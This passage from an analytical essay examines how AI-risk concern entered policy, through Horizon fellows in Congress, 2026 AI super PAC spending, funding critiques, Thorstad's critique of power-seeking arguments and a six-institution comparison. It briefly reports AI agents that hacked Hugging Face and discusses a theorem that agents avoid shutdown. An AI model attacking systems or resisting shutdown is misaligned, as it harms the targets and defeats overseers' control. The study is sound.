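Supporters of these fellowships argue that Congress badly needs people who understand the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes Horizon's aim as closing the gap between policymakers and new technology. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, objects in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that the fellows may work on laws in which their funder has an interest.

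A charity, not a company, paid the fellows, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Evidence of results is missing. A researcher could compare the bills and questions from offices that had a fellow with those from similar offices that applied for one but did not get one. Without such a comparison, the placements are evidence only of access. Congress passed no law on frontier AI while the fellows were there.

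### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 the sums in electoral politics were much larger. A super PAC is an American committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and similar groups before the midterm elections. The total includes Anthropic's donations, so it combines money for and against stricter rules.

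Leading the Future, the best-known group on the industry's side, planned in February to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports this and Meta's plans to spend $65 million on state races. Opponents of Leading the Future had formed Public First, which hoped to raise $50 million and had a $20 million pledge from Anthropic. By October, Leading the Future had $50 million from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

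Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress that summer (Truthout, *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*). The balance shifted in the autumn, when the group declared no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*) and money surged in on the pro-safety side (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

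The effect of this spending is hard to judge. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a *New York Times* analysis that found that candidates backed by the four main AI super PACs almost always won. But much of the money went to safe seats and to front-runners who would probably have won anyway. Donors who back likely winners may be paying for a friendly hearing afterwards, and we can't tell from vote totals whether they got one.

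### Did money and status replace argument?

*The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the German liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, argues that the debate "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network shaped it. It names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the billionaires behind the network, and calls California's SB 1047 perhaps the best example of their political influence. The governor vetoed that bill, which weakens the example. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes the narrower charge that people close to Anthropic finance groups that present themselves as independent.

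Status can have a similar effect without money. A politician might take up the subject because Hinton has a Nobel Prize, without having examined his argument. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" and that this weakens AI governance.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the strength of the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he finds the argument too weak for the attention it receives. He points to the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute's fortune and SB 1047, and says that so much policy interest needs "a correspondingly strong argument".

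Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He writes that money would be useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that finds power useful will not necessarily pursue it by any means, and an agent that wants some power will not necessarily want enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI threatens extinction requires an agent that wants that much power, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have mostly established weaker claims.

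Thorstad's main technical objection is to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that shuffling an agent's preferences among the possible outcomes mostly produces agents that would avoid being switched off, because staying on keeps more outcomes available. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the preferences it has, not on shuffled ones. For example, a decent person's preference for helping an old lady across the street is not just luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

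This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad is less convincing when he tries to show that modern systems understand what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much more capable generation of models and could presumably have explained why hacking a company is wrong, but they did it anyway. However, the attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, so it weakens his example more than his conclusion.

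A policy also needs a stronger argument the more it spends or restricts. Britain's first £100 million for its taskforce, or a rule that companies must report incidents, can be reasonable even if catastrophe is unlikely. A permanent ban backed by life imprisonment needs a far stronger argument. Thorstad's standard therefore matters most for bills like Sobel's and much less for most of the measures governments have taken, many of which also protect against misuse.

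Defenders of the warnings reply first that most of the signatories have no such funding. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and no donor was paying all of them. The point holds for the signatories but less well for the organisers, who had salaries, offices and time to approach people, so funding is a better explanation of who could run the campaigns than of who agreed with them.

They also point to people who warn against their own interest. Zvi mentions Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because he was helping to design chips that would speed up AI. Zvi argues that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and says that current employees, especially at Anthropic, feel pressure not to. This is decent evidence that the employees' concern is sincere, but a company could still be using fear as marketing if it wanted its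 chief executive to issue warnings and everyone else to keep quiet.

Crozier's charge faces a similar difficulty. Tallinn has a financial interest in Anthropic, and groups he supports ought to disclose that. But ControlAI wants to outlaw the technology Anthropic is trying to build, and Tegmark signed the statement against the company's share sale. Both would be odd if these groups were a front for Anthropic.

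Finally, defenders say that their opponents also spend heavily. That makes money a poor explanation of why the concern gained ground, because companies had far more meetings with officials in Brussels and Westminster than campaigners did. The defenders' own funding could still be harmful, since both sides can buy influence.

### Inside the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues give the most detailed account of how people concerned about advanced AI maintain their beliefs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom, follows online debates and takes a job at a company that builds language models. At each step the student meets people who already share the same view, and eventually becomes someone officials consult.

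They argue that this community has fused moral conviction with claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can evaluate its claims. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's business in November 2022 is only a rough test of how much depended on money, because other donors remained. His fund dissolved, but the community carried on, and governments took up the concern much faster in the following year than they had before.

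In a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. The first claim is plausible, because people who forecast AI progress for one another have good reason to keep discussing how soon advanced AI will arrive. The second claim fits the race for general AI, and the way members of Congress talk about chips, better than it fits the researchers. For example, two of the eight planners of the Singapore meeting work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

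Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related but gentler criticism. Researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's bad habits, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Peer review is slow and often conservative, but it makes researchers answer critics they did not choose, which is hard to replicate in a forum whose readers mostly agree with each other.

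### Six institutions compared

If private access to experts were decisive, the institutions with the closest contact should have gone furthest.

| Institution | Main brokers | Exposure to the concern | Furthest stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliament | ControlAI; Alex Sobel | More than 150 members briefed, mostly one at a time | Inquiry |
| British government | Matt Clifford; Ian Hogarth; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advisers and researchers working inside government | Political commitment |
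| US Congress | Chuck Schumer; visiting scientists; Horizon fellows | Public hearings, closed forums and private briefings | Inquiry |
| European Union | Future of Life Institute; the chairs of the code's drafting groups | Open letters and lobbying, then experts writing the code | Binding rule |
| OECD | Its foresight staff; Stuart Russell | The same experts meeting every six to eight weeks | Expert body |
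| United Nations | António Guterres; Yoshua Bengio | Occasional briefings for diplomats | Expert body |

The evidence only partly fits the pattern. The EU went furthest, although its experts had no special access until the law existed and the code needed drafting. Congress did the least, even though it heard the most famous witnesses. The think tank's head counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed general AI or loss of control, about 7 per cent of the total, and considers only about three members real champions. If converts were spread this thinly in the ring network, few members would have two among their contacts.

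The OECD had the regular contact that complex contagion needs. An OECD note sets out 90-minute meetings, mostly online, under a rule that nobody may reveal who said what. The rule made it easier for members to speak frankly, but harder for a minister to learn that a respected colleague had changed their mind. The UN had much less of this contact. Of 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, the think tank's head found 15 that mentioned superintelligence and one that mentioned "takeover". A search for single words will have missed some relevant submissions, but not hundreds.

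Six cases cannot settle the matter, particularly since the institutions have different powers. Britain allows a closer comparison because its government and Parliament share the same newspapers, scientists and public. Yet in 2023 ministers acted within months, while the select committees hardly moved. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the government's change of approach to a perceived crisis and to the presentation of AI as a threat to humanity, but MPs lived through the same crisis and read the same warnings.

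The difference came partly from power and partly from numbers. A few advisers who saw each other constantly could give Sunak all the confirmation he needed, whereas ControlAI had to find supporters one by one among some 1,400 MPs and peers, most of whom had never discussed the subject with a colleague.
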